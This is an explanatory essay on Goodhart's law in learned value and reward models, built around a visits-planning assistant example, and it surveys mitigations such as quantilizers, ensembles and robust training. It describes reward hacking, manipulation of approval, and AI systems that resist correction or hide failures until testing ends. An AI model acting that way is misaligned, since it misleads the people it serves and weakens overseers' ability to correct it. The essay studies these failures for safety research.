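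A perfect model of people's approval would also accept whatever they approve by mistake. If a system learns what is good by predicting which outputs make people press a "like" button, then as its predictions improve, "good" comes closer to meaning "whatever gets the button pressed". For example, a perfect model of the evaluators who approved of a robot hand in front of a ball would give that picture the same score as a real grasp.

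Human judgement works fairly well in ordinary life partly because few of the options people meet were found by searching for things they would approve of. When the woman chooses between two plans in the evening, she will rarely see one that exploits a gap in her judgement. If she chose among a million, she would probably find some. An exact copy of her judgement would have the same gaps, and it would be used to search far more options than she ever could.

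A more faithful value model can make things worse. People often defend a choice they did not make if someone tells them it was theirs. A model of the woman faithful enough to capture this would predict that she approves of more plans when the assistant introduces them with "as you asked", and an assistant that maximised her approval would start saying it. The more causes of approval a model captures, the more ways an assistant has to win approval without giving people what they want.

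A developer can reduce the damage by having the model predict a better kind of judgement, such as what the woman would say after the visit, a month later, or after someone had explained exactly who would be coming. Each of these judgements excludes some mistakes, but a system can also influence later judgements, for example by making her dependent on visits.

The alternative is to treat people's judgements as evidence about their values instead of as the target. A system that represents the woman as a person with beliefs, wants and weaknesses can at least distinguish a plan that is good for her from one she would call good. It will predict her button presses less accurately than a model built only for that purpose, because it leaves out influences unrelated to her values. But it still needs a way to identify those influences.

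### What could show that a model is correct

If a value model gave every option its true value, the highest-scoring option would be the best one, and searching harder could only help. Premise 5 would then be false. The assistant would still have to predict what will happen, since a correct score for "a pleasant afternoon with a neighbour" is little use if the assistant wrongly predicts that the neighbour will come. The important question is whether any evidence could produce such a model, or show that a developer had one.

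More choices of the same kind would not be enough, because they cannot separate the value of company from politeness or a reluctance to ask. Some questions may also have no definite answer. But a developer only needs a model without errors large enough for optimisation to exploit. This is easier to achieve than a model that is correct in every detail, and the developer can calculate how much testing it would take.

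Suppose the developer wants that, on 95% of days, none of the assistant's 300 plans is badly overrated. Then at most about 1 plan in 5,850 can be badly overrated. To establish this with 95% confidence, the developer would have to check about 17,500 random plans without finding one, which would take the woman 48 years at one plan an evening.

Testing only the plans that the assistant selects is much more efficient, because the developer does not have to test thousands of plans that the assistant would never book. If 59 selected plans in a row turn out well, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of selected plans are bad. This is the best reason to think that practical safety does not require a perfect model.

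However, people have to live through the selected plans to test them, so the method is better suited to mistakes that spoil one afternoon than to mistakes nobody can undo. The result applies only to the same kind of days and the same amount of search as in the test. Somebody also has to say whether each plan turned out well. If the woman says so only to be polite, 59 good reports show only that the assistant's plans reliably get polite answers. It is much harder to check independently what makes an afternoon worthwhile than to check whether a program works.

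### A race between learning and optimisation

Some alignment researchers accept that value models will always contain errors but doubt that they will matter. They point out that the things people care about tend to come together. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a system can vary each attribute freely if it has the resources, but real systems choose actions, and most actions affect many attributes at once. With only four visitors available, the visits assistant cannot easily give the woman more company without also giving her conversation, news of the neighbourhood and someone who would notice if she fell. It would need unusual options, such as a robot, to increase one of these and lose the others.

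The more features a value model includes, the harder it is to satisfy them all and still leave out something important. So at any level of capability, there is a margin of error within which a value model is good enough. As systems become more capable, they find more ways to separate things that used to go together, and the margin shrinks. But more capable systems should also learn values more accurately. The outcome depends on whether the errors shrink faster than the margin.

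There are good reasons for optimism. A system with a better original policy needs less selection to reach the same quality. If half of the assistant's plans were excellent, it could choose from just a handful, so an error found in one plan in 200 would rarely matter. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the larger policy did not exploit reward models any more than the smaller one did. Razin and colleagues note that developers usually train on a reward model for only a few passes through the data, because the true reward can start to fall if they continue. Some proxies also remain reliable under extreme optimisation. AI systems trained to maximise their score in the Atari game Breakout become very good at it, because such a small game has no perverse way to score.

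More capable systems might also reduce judgement error. One that has read what millions of people have written about loneliness, pride and good manners may be better than a neighbour at telling when an old woman is being polite. It could also suggest a test, such as letting her answer in private. It would still have to make the mild assumption that people mostly mean what they write.

The weak point in this argument is that capability does not reduce all errors equally. A more capable system is clearly better at predicting what people will approve of, because it has plenty of evidence about approval. Progress on the difference between approval and value is harder to measure, so developers have less to train on. A system's prediction error could therefore fall fast enough while its judgement error does not, and its test results would look excellent throughout.

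The scaling evidence does not settle which side of the race is faster. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, ε² must fall as fast as n rises to keep the limit on regret unchanged. *RewardDance* found that larger image generators gained more from larger reward models, and suggests that bigger generators need correspondingly bigger reward models to reach their potential. This fits the idea of a race, but the finding concerns image quality, not how badly things go wrong when the reward model falls behind.

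The number of ways something can happen is little evidence of how likely it is. There are many more ways for a bridge to collapse than to stand, yet most bridges stand. This weakens the sceptical argument that optimists must show why good outcomes are likely because the race can go badly in more ways than it can go well. A better sceptical argument is that engineers know how much weight a bridge can hold, but nobody yet knows the equivalent limit for a value model.

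### From an unknown breaking point to a limit

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. A discrepancy always remains between a system's score and the true goal. Whether strong optimisation then does harm depends on whether the discrepancy or the goal has the heavier tail, which nobody can measure because nobody can write the goal down. According to the paper, the discrepancy is unlikely to have the lighter tail, because it can grow in any of the many directions that the objective leaves open. Developers therefore cannot locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, and without a limit they risk passing it.

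The proofs behind this show that severe failure is possible, but they give no reason to treat it as "a plausible default", as the paper does. The paper takes them from El-Mhamdi and Hoang and from Majka and El-Mhamdi, and acknowledges that they cover only particular families of distributions. In what Majka and El-Mhamdi call the benign case, the goal keeps rising and there is no breaking point. Their worst case, in which selection drives the goal to its minimum, is a single construction. When they drop the assumption that error and goal are independent, they have no results for goals with heavy tails.

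Not knowing where a breaking point lies is also not enough to justify a limit. The breaking point has to be close enough to reach, and passing it has to lose more value than stopping early would. Suppose the visits assistant gets plans worth 2.5 points on average by searching 100 plans, and could get 3.9 by searching 10,000, unless there is a breaking point in between. If passing it would only reduce the value to 0, the wider search is worthwhile as long as the chance of a breaking point is below about 35%. If passing it would mean a loss of 60 points, the chance has to be below about 2%. The argument for a limit therefore depends mostly on how much could be lost. The example also supports the paper's case, because stopping early gives up only 1.4 points even though the wider search covers 100 times as many plans.

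The paper also argues that highly optimised systems with some autonomy will tend to preserve themselves, gain resources and resist correction, because these help with almost any goal. If so, passing the breaking point could be irreversible, and a developer could not simply watch for the first signs of harm and turn back. The argument depends mostly on this premise, because without it developers could often find the breaking point by moving towards it slowly and collecting fresh human judgements on the way. For example, the woman's daughter would switch off the visits assistant after it booked one terrible day.

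Even if a limit is necessary, the paper does not say where to put it. It suggests stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it cannot optimise further. But a developer who doesn't know where the breaking point is cannot tell whether the margin is wide enough.

Laidlaw and colleagues' formula offers a partial answer, because it sets a limit based on how far a policy has moved from behaviour that people already accept. With a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed scores, picking from the top 10% of the assistant's plans guarantees an improvement on average, wherever the breaking point is. But the correlation has to be with the target values. If the developer measured the 0.9 against the woman's ratings, the formula guarantees only that she will rate the plans more highly.

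## How to act on a value model known to be wrong

If better modelling cannot remove every harmful error, a developer has to weaken one of the argument's other premises.

### Optimising less

Optimisation favours options the model overrates (premise 4), so the most direct remedy is to optimise less. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a precise way to do this, called a quantilizer. It starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It then ranks the actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

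No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it was under that distribution. Suppose a charity worker used to plan the woman's visits, and 1 plan in 1,000 led to a serious fall. If the assistant picks from the top 1% of the plans the worker might have made, q is 0.01 and the chance of a fall is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. The chance reaches 0.1 only if every harmful plan scores in the top 1%. The bound holds even if the developer doesn't know which plans are harmful or why the model overrates them.

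Best-of-100 selection obeys the same limit, because it makes no plan more than 100 times as likely. But the quantilizer averages a higher score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 1% average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100 averages 2.5. Taylor proved that this advantage is general. As a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* explains, if all you know about the true costs is that a base policy has a limited expected cost, no method gets a higher score than a quantilizer for the same worst-case expected cost.

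The choice of q matters a great deal. Take the earlier example in which 1 plan in 200 is worth nothing but scores 1, and the model correctly scores all the others, which range evenly from 0 to 0.9:

| How the assistant picks | Chance of a flawed plan | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5% | 0.45 |
| From the top 20% | 2.5% | 0.79 |
| From the top 10% | 5% | 0.81 |
| From the top 1% | 50% | 0.45 |
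| Best of 300 | 78% | 0.20 |

Picking from the top 10% works very well in this example, but picking from the top 1% is no better than picking at random, because half of the top 1% of plans are flawed. A developer who doesn't know how common flawed plans are can't tell which cutoff to use. *Embedded Agency* (2019) leaves open how to choose the cutoff and where a trusted distribution would come from.

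Quantilizers also lose performance when the best options are rare. If the charity worker would think of a brilliant plan only once in 10,000 tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 100 tries, and it never chooses a plan she would never think of.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee also requires a limit on how large the benefits omitted from the score can be. Without one, the trusted actions might look harmless on average only because a few enormous hidden benefits offset some enormous hidden harms. Selecting by score could then keep the harms and lose the benefits.

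Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies, using human demonstrations as the trusted distribution. In one task, a one-legged robot that was supposed to hop forward was rewarded for leaning forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks and scored badly on the true measure, and the quantilizers beat it every time. They did not consistently beat plain imitation, which copies the demonstrations without selecting among them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, a car between two hills and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The experiments are therefore better evidence that quantilizers avoid disasters than that they improve on what people already do.

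*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) studies an agent that sees a false reward in some states. Suppose 100 states show a reward of at least 0.9, but 5 of them are corrupt and really worth 0. An agent that picks one of the 100 at random and stays there gets at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 on average. An agent that goes to the highest visible reward could end up in a corrupt state permanently. The guarantee for the random choice is weaker in environments where the agent cannot stay in a good state.

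### When the choice comes round every day

MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the visits assistant has to choose a plan every day. If the charity worker's plans carry a 1 in 1,000 risk of a fall each day, the risk over 30 days is about 3%. At the quantilizer's limit of 1 in 10 a day, the 30-day risk is about 96%.

Some harms come only from repetition. Suppose the worker fills the woman's whole day with visitors once in 100 days. Seven such days in a row would then happen by chance about once in 100 trillion weeks. But if these days score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks one every day, producing a week the worker would almost never plan, even though each day in it is reasonably normal.

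The assistant could instead quantilize over plans for the whole month, so that the limit applies to the month's total harm. To keep the risk of a fall below 10%, q would have to be at least 0.3, which leaves little room for selection. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming that harms are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy. That assumption is doubtful for harms that build up over a week of full days.

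### Penalties, softer selection and early stopping

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves on average, but individual outputs can still become much more likely, so it can fail when errors have heavy tails. A quantilizer limits how much more likely any output can become. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add that a KL penalty does not correct the reward model's errors. The penalty also holds the policy back where the developer has good reason to think that a large change would help.

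Several methods reduce how strongly best-of-n selection favours the highest-scoring outputs. Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be picked. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this requires tuning both n and a temperature, and proposes Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of outputs. This method has only one parameter to tune and provably approximates the policy that KL-penalised training aims for, so a developer can try different strengths without retraining the model. Another approach subtracts a penalty from the score for distance from the original policy. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) motivates this approach with an earlier experiment in which a quarter of the labels were wrong and plain best-of-n got worse beyond 16 samples.

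The gains from softer selection can be small. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots, with 75 candidates for each choice. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Some soft settings raised this by 8 or 9 percentage points, but the softest lost most of that gain. No setting was best for every type of error, and the paper calls the method "a modest mitigation".

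Early stopping has a clearer guarantee and a clearer drawback. In artificial environments, Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule prevented every fall in the true reward. It also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was known to be close to the true reward.

### What a system should conclude from its own errors

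An assistant that knows its value model is wrong might be expected to behave differently from one that trusts it. Armstrong's essay *All I know is Goodhart* explains why that need not happen. Write the true value as

U = V + W

where V is the proxy and W is the unknown error. If the system thinks any error W is exactly as likely as its opposite, -W, the errors average zero. The system's best estimate of U is then V, and it maximises the proxy as if it were certain.

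Armstrong points out that people who worry about Goodhart's law don't believe that errors are symmetrical. In his example, a factory is meant to make nails, and the proxy V counts straight pieces of metal. The error W is the number of nails minus the number of pieces. Reversing the sign of W gives a goal of twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody would want. People expect that maximising V would leave them worse off than some default policy. A system given this information can rule out every W for which maximising V would have been fine. The remaining errors no longer average zero, so the system no longer just maximises V.

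In the visits calculation, this kind of warning can leave the assistant's plan almost unchanged. Under the assistant's straight-line model, ten hours of company scores highest, at about 30. Suppose the developer tells the assistant only that the highest-scoring day is no better than a one-hour day, which scores about 3. Taken literally, this rules out only ten hours, so the assistant books nine hours and 59 minutes. A commenter on Armstrong's essay objects more generally that, without some known structure in the errors, the system will find a different bad policy that the warning doesn't cover.

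If the assistant also assumes that value changes smoothly with the length of the visit, the warning helps much more. Fitting a curve to the spring line and to a ten-hour day worth 3 points gives a peak at about five and a half hours. That is still so long that she would rather spend the day alone, but the regret falls from 64 to about 12. Armstrong accepts that the warning alone is not enough to find a good goal. He hopes that adding everything else people know about their uncertainty would further reduce the Goodhart effect or remove it. A second commenter doubts that a system with only the proxy could work out how the proxy is likely to be wrong. That information has to come from people, who can supply only the part they are aware of.

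### Asking several reward models

Developers can also look for errors by training several reward models and checking where they disagree. At each of three sizes, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. Yet on two tasks, models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best. Optimising a policy against one of the models increased the disagreement.

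An ensemble combines the scores, for example by taking their average or median, or by subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to give the models a common zero point to make the median meaningful. Ensembles resisted over-optimisation better than single models, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs. But pretraining a new language model for every member takes a lot of compute. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a less compute-intensive kind of pessimism for best-of-n selection, which uses a single reward model without retraining it.

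Ensembles fail when all the members make the same mistake. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, optimised summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and an assistant model overused formulaic layouts. No ensemble prevented this, because every member scored these outputs highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result when several language models judged answers to school mathematics problems. Their combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but with long training it kept rising while accuracy fell.

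Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why adding more judges stops helping. If each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J - 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 60% of a single judge's, and 100 judges reduce it to 50.5%. Adding more judges can't reduce it below 50%, which is what two independent judges would achieve.

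Disagreement between the judges cannot reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by moving a quantity from the shared error to the true quality of each answer, which leaves every judge's scores unchanged. The scores therefore cannot separate true quality from shared error. If the woman picks visits out of politeness, five reward models trained on her picks will all score visits as something she enjoys. Ensembles can therefore help with errors that come from limited data or randomness in training, but not with errors that come from flawed human evidence.

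### Training for the worst plausible case

Robust training assumes that the learned scores may be wrong by up to a certain amount and prepares for the worst errors within that limit. The standard version maximises the value that a policy is sure to achieve. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too pessimistic, and minimise the worst possible regret instead. (Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here distributions over reward functions.)

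Suppose three plans score 10, 8 and 7, and the errors in the three scores could add up to 5 points. The assistant may choose at random, with any probabilities it likes:

| Method | Chance of booking each plan | Worst average value | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100%, 0%, 0% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard robust | 33%, 33%, 33% | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Regret-robust | 67%, 27%, 7% | 5.9 | 2.4 |

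Standard robust training gives every plan the same probability, since that minimises exposure to an error about any one plan. This ignores the information that the first plan looks best. The regret-robust policy still favours the first plan but gives the others enough probability to limit the loss if one of them turns out to be better.

Wang and colleagues turned the idea into a small bonus added to the reward during training. They tested it on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, using a second reward model as the gold evaluator. The figures are the highest gold scores each method reached, averaged over five runs and measured from the starting policy:

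| Training method | Peak gold score |
|---|---|
| Regret-robust | 1.43 |
| GRPO (a standard method) | 1.27 |
| PPO (a standard method) | 1.20 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
| Standard robust | 0.79 |

The ensembles did worse than training with no protection, which seems to conflict with the results of Eisenstein and colleagues and suggests that the benefit of ensembles depends on the set-up. Regret-robust training raised the peak gold score, but scores could still fall once a policy moved too far, so a developer would still need to know when to stop training. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to decide how large an error to prepare for and to tune other settings. A developer with such a model might do better to train on it.

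Their theory also gives the method limited support. They prove that regret-robust training beats standard robust training when the reward model ranks every answer correctly. But in that case, choosing the highest-scoring answer would be best, and there would be no Goodhart effect to guard against. Like other experiments with a gold evaluator, theirs cannot test for faults in the human judges.

### Asking again

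Continued correction weakens premise 3, that the system uses the model in cases the evidence does not cover. The developer collects new human judgements on the options that the optimised system produces, refits the model, and repeats the process.

This can be very efficient, because the optimiser picks the cases where the model is most wrong. In the visits calculation, data from 100 spring days left the assistant unable to tell which way the curve bends, with a standard error of 1.3 on a true coefficient of -1. Suppose it then books one ten-hour day, which the woman honestly scores at -60. Adding that one score to the spring data reduces the standard error to about 0.04, and the assistant's next recommendation is close to the correct two hours. Fresh comparisons similarly helped Christiano and colleagues when their system would only defend at Pong.

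Refitting the model to new feedback works only if the new judgement is right. If the woman is too polite to complain and gives the ten-hour day a 20, the refitted curve still rises at ten hours and the assistant books another. With more feedback from a faulty judge, the model learns the judge's faults more precisely. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed every test their evaluators wrote, and would have kept passing in any number of further rounds with the same evaluators.

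Somebody also has to notice the mistake. A ten-hour day is easy to notice, but the woman might not connect a slow loss of contact with her old friends to the assistant's plans. One commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* observes that people can stop a process that is making them unhappy because they have access to their own values, and that an AI system lacks this access. But people's access is only partial, because their introspection is limited.

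Watching for early signs of trouble also has limits. According to *Embedded Agency*, the four Goodhart mechanisms tend to appear in sequence as optimisation increases, with the adversarial kind last. Anyone who hopes to manipulate a measure has a reason to wait until testing is over. A system that behaved well through many rounds of mild optimisation may therefore still fail in a new way when it becomes more powerful.

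Finally, the mistake has to be reversible. The woman can recover from one exhausting day, and the assistant learns a lot from it. If the day ends in a broken hip, the improved model comes too late for her. Limited optimisation and continued correction therefore work well together. A quantilizer or an early stop keeps the first mistakes small, and the new feedback shows where it is safe to optimise further. However, progress is slower, and people have to keep taking the time to give feedback.

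### Getting better evidence

Better evidence would weaken premise 2, that the human evidence is systematically flawed. Different kinds of evidence tend to have different flaws. Choices can reveal preferences that people fail to put into words, as in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, while statements can cover situations that have never come up.

Afrin and Shihab show that a developer who checks a set of judges against only one outside measure cannot distinguish random noise in that measure from an error that all the judges share. A second outside measure lets the developer separate the two, provided the measures' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. For the visits assistant, the two measures might be the woman's answers on a private button and a nurse's notes on how well she is sleeping and eating. The method fails if the same thing distorts both measures, for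 example if she also pretends to the nurse that she is fine. Afrin and Shihab think the method is most credible when the two measures work in different ways.

Developers could also ask people to deliberate before they answer. The interviews by Petitmengin and colleagues suggest that careful questioning helps people recall what they chose, though not necessarily why. Deliberation takes time, and it can change a preference as well as reveal it. If someone prefers two short visits at first but one long visit after half an hour's discussion, the developer still has to decide which answer to use.

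Some researchers want to replace the single score with a richer account of what people value and why. If such an account included the woman's wish to feel useful by making the tea, the assistant could infer that a carer should not take over the task, even if no such carer appears in the evidence. It could not infer this from a number attached to "an hour of company". But the account depends on people's explanations, the part of their testimony that psychologists have found least reliable. The over-optimisation experiments by Gao, Wu and others all used single scores, so they don't show whether richer accounts would be more reliable under optimisation.

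### An agent that holds values

The remedies discussed so far keep a value model that scores options and a system that searches for high scores. Some alignment researchers reject this design, and premise 1 with it. They argue that the trouble comes from making a system search for whatever an evaluator would rate highest, and that an agent with its own values has no reason to do this.

Its main illustration is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If she made him care above all about doing what she would evaluate as working hard, he would gain from any plan that fooled her, so she would need to judge correctly every plan he could think of. If she instead made him care about working hard, he would gain nothing he wanted by deceiving her, so she would no longer need to judge every plan correctly.

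On this view, values are influences on how a person thinks, including which plans they consider. Values do not have to be exact. A student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both work hard and learn a lot. It also makes no sense to literally maximise a value, because the input that most strongly triggered a person's love of sweets would more likely be some bizarre stimulus than a life full of sweets.

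An agent of this kind would also have a reason to guard against its own errors. If it wants to make diamonds, it can predict that searching for plans that it would overrate will produce few diamonds, so it won't search for them. It may still overrate a plan by accident, but such errors are usually small, whereas a system that searches for the highest-rated plan also selects for large errors in its ratings.

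Humans are evidence that an agent can act well on a value model it knows to be wrong. Someone who loves his brother has only a rough idea of what his brother wants. Yet he can foresee that becoming much more intelligent would not lead him to ruin his brother's life, as it would if imperfect values always led to disaster under strong optimisation. He would never rate a trillion plans for his brother's future and carry out the top one, because he knows it would probably be a mistake.

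Strong search may bring the problem back, because a more capable agent considers more options. Searching in small steps doesn't prevent this by itself. Suppose the visits assistant adds half an hour of company whenever that looks like an improvement, instead of comparing hundreds of plans. With the straight-line model, it goes from one hour to ten in 18 steps, because each step looks slightly better than the last. To stop in time, it has to recognise that its judgement of long days is unreliable. A reflective agent might manage this, but it would need the same knowledge of its own errors that Armstrong's system needed.

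Another difficulty is that a reflective agent protects the values it has. If training has left the assistant caring about full calendars, it will take care to judge accurately how full they are. Defenders of the argument answer that this is a different problem from the optimiser's curse, and that small differences in values can be harmless, as they usually are within a family. That is fair, but the woman is still harmed if the difference is large. Families also share biology and upbringing, which keep their differences small.

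Critics say that the human example proves little, because evolution built care for relatives into human brains over countless generations, and people are weak optimisers compared with a future AI system. Defenders reply that evolution explains where the mechanism came from, not why it works, and that billions of people show that it does. Both points seem right. The example shows that imperfect values need not lead to disaster at human levels of intelligence, but it gives no method for producing such values in a machine. People's confidence about how they would act if they were far more intelligent is also a forecast based on introspection.

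The support for this proposal comes from thought experiments and introspection. A direct test would compare the two kinds of agent as their ability to search increases, but it would first have to establish which kind each agent is. Their behaviour in training may not reveal this, because a child who works hard and a child who wants to be seen working hard act alike as long as their mother judges correctly.
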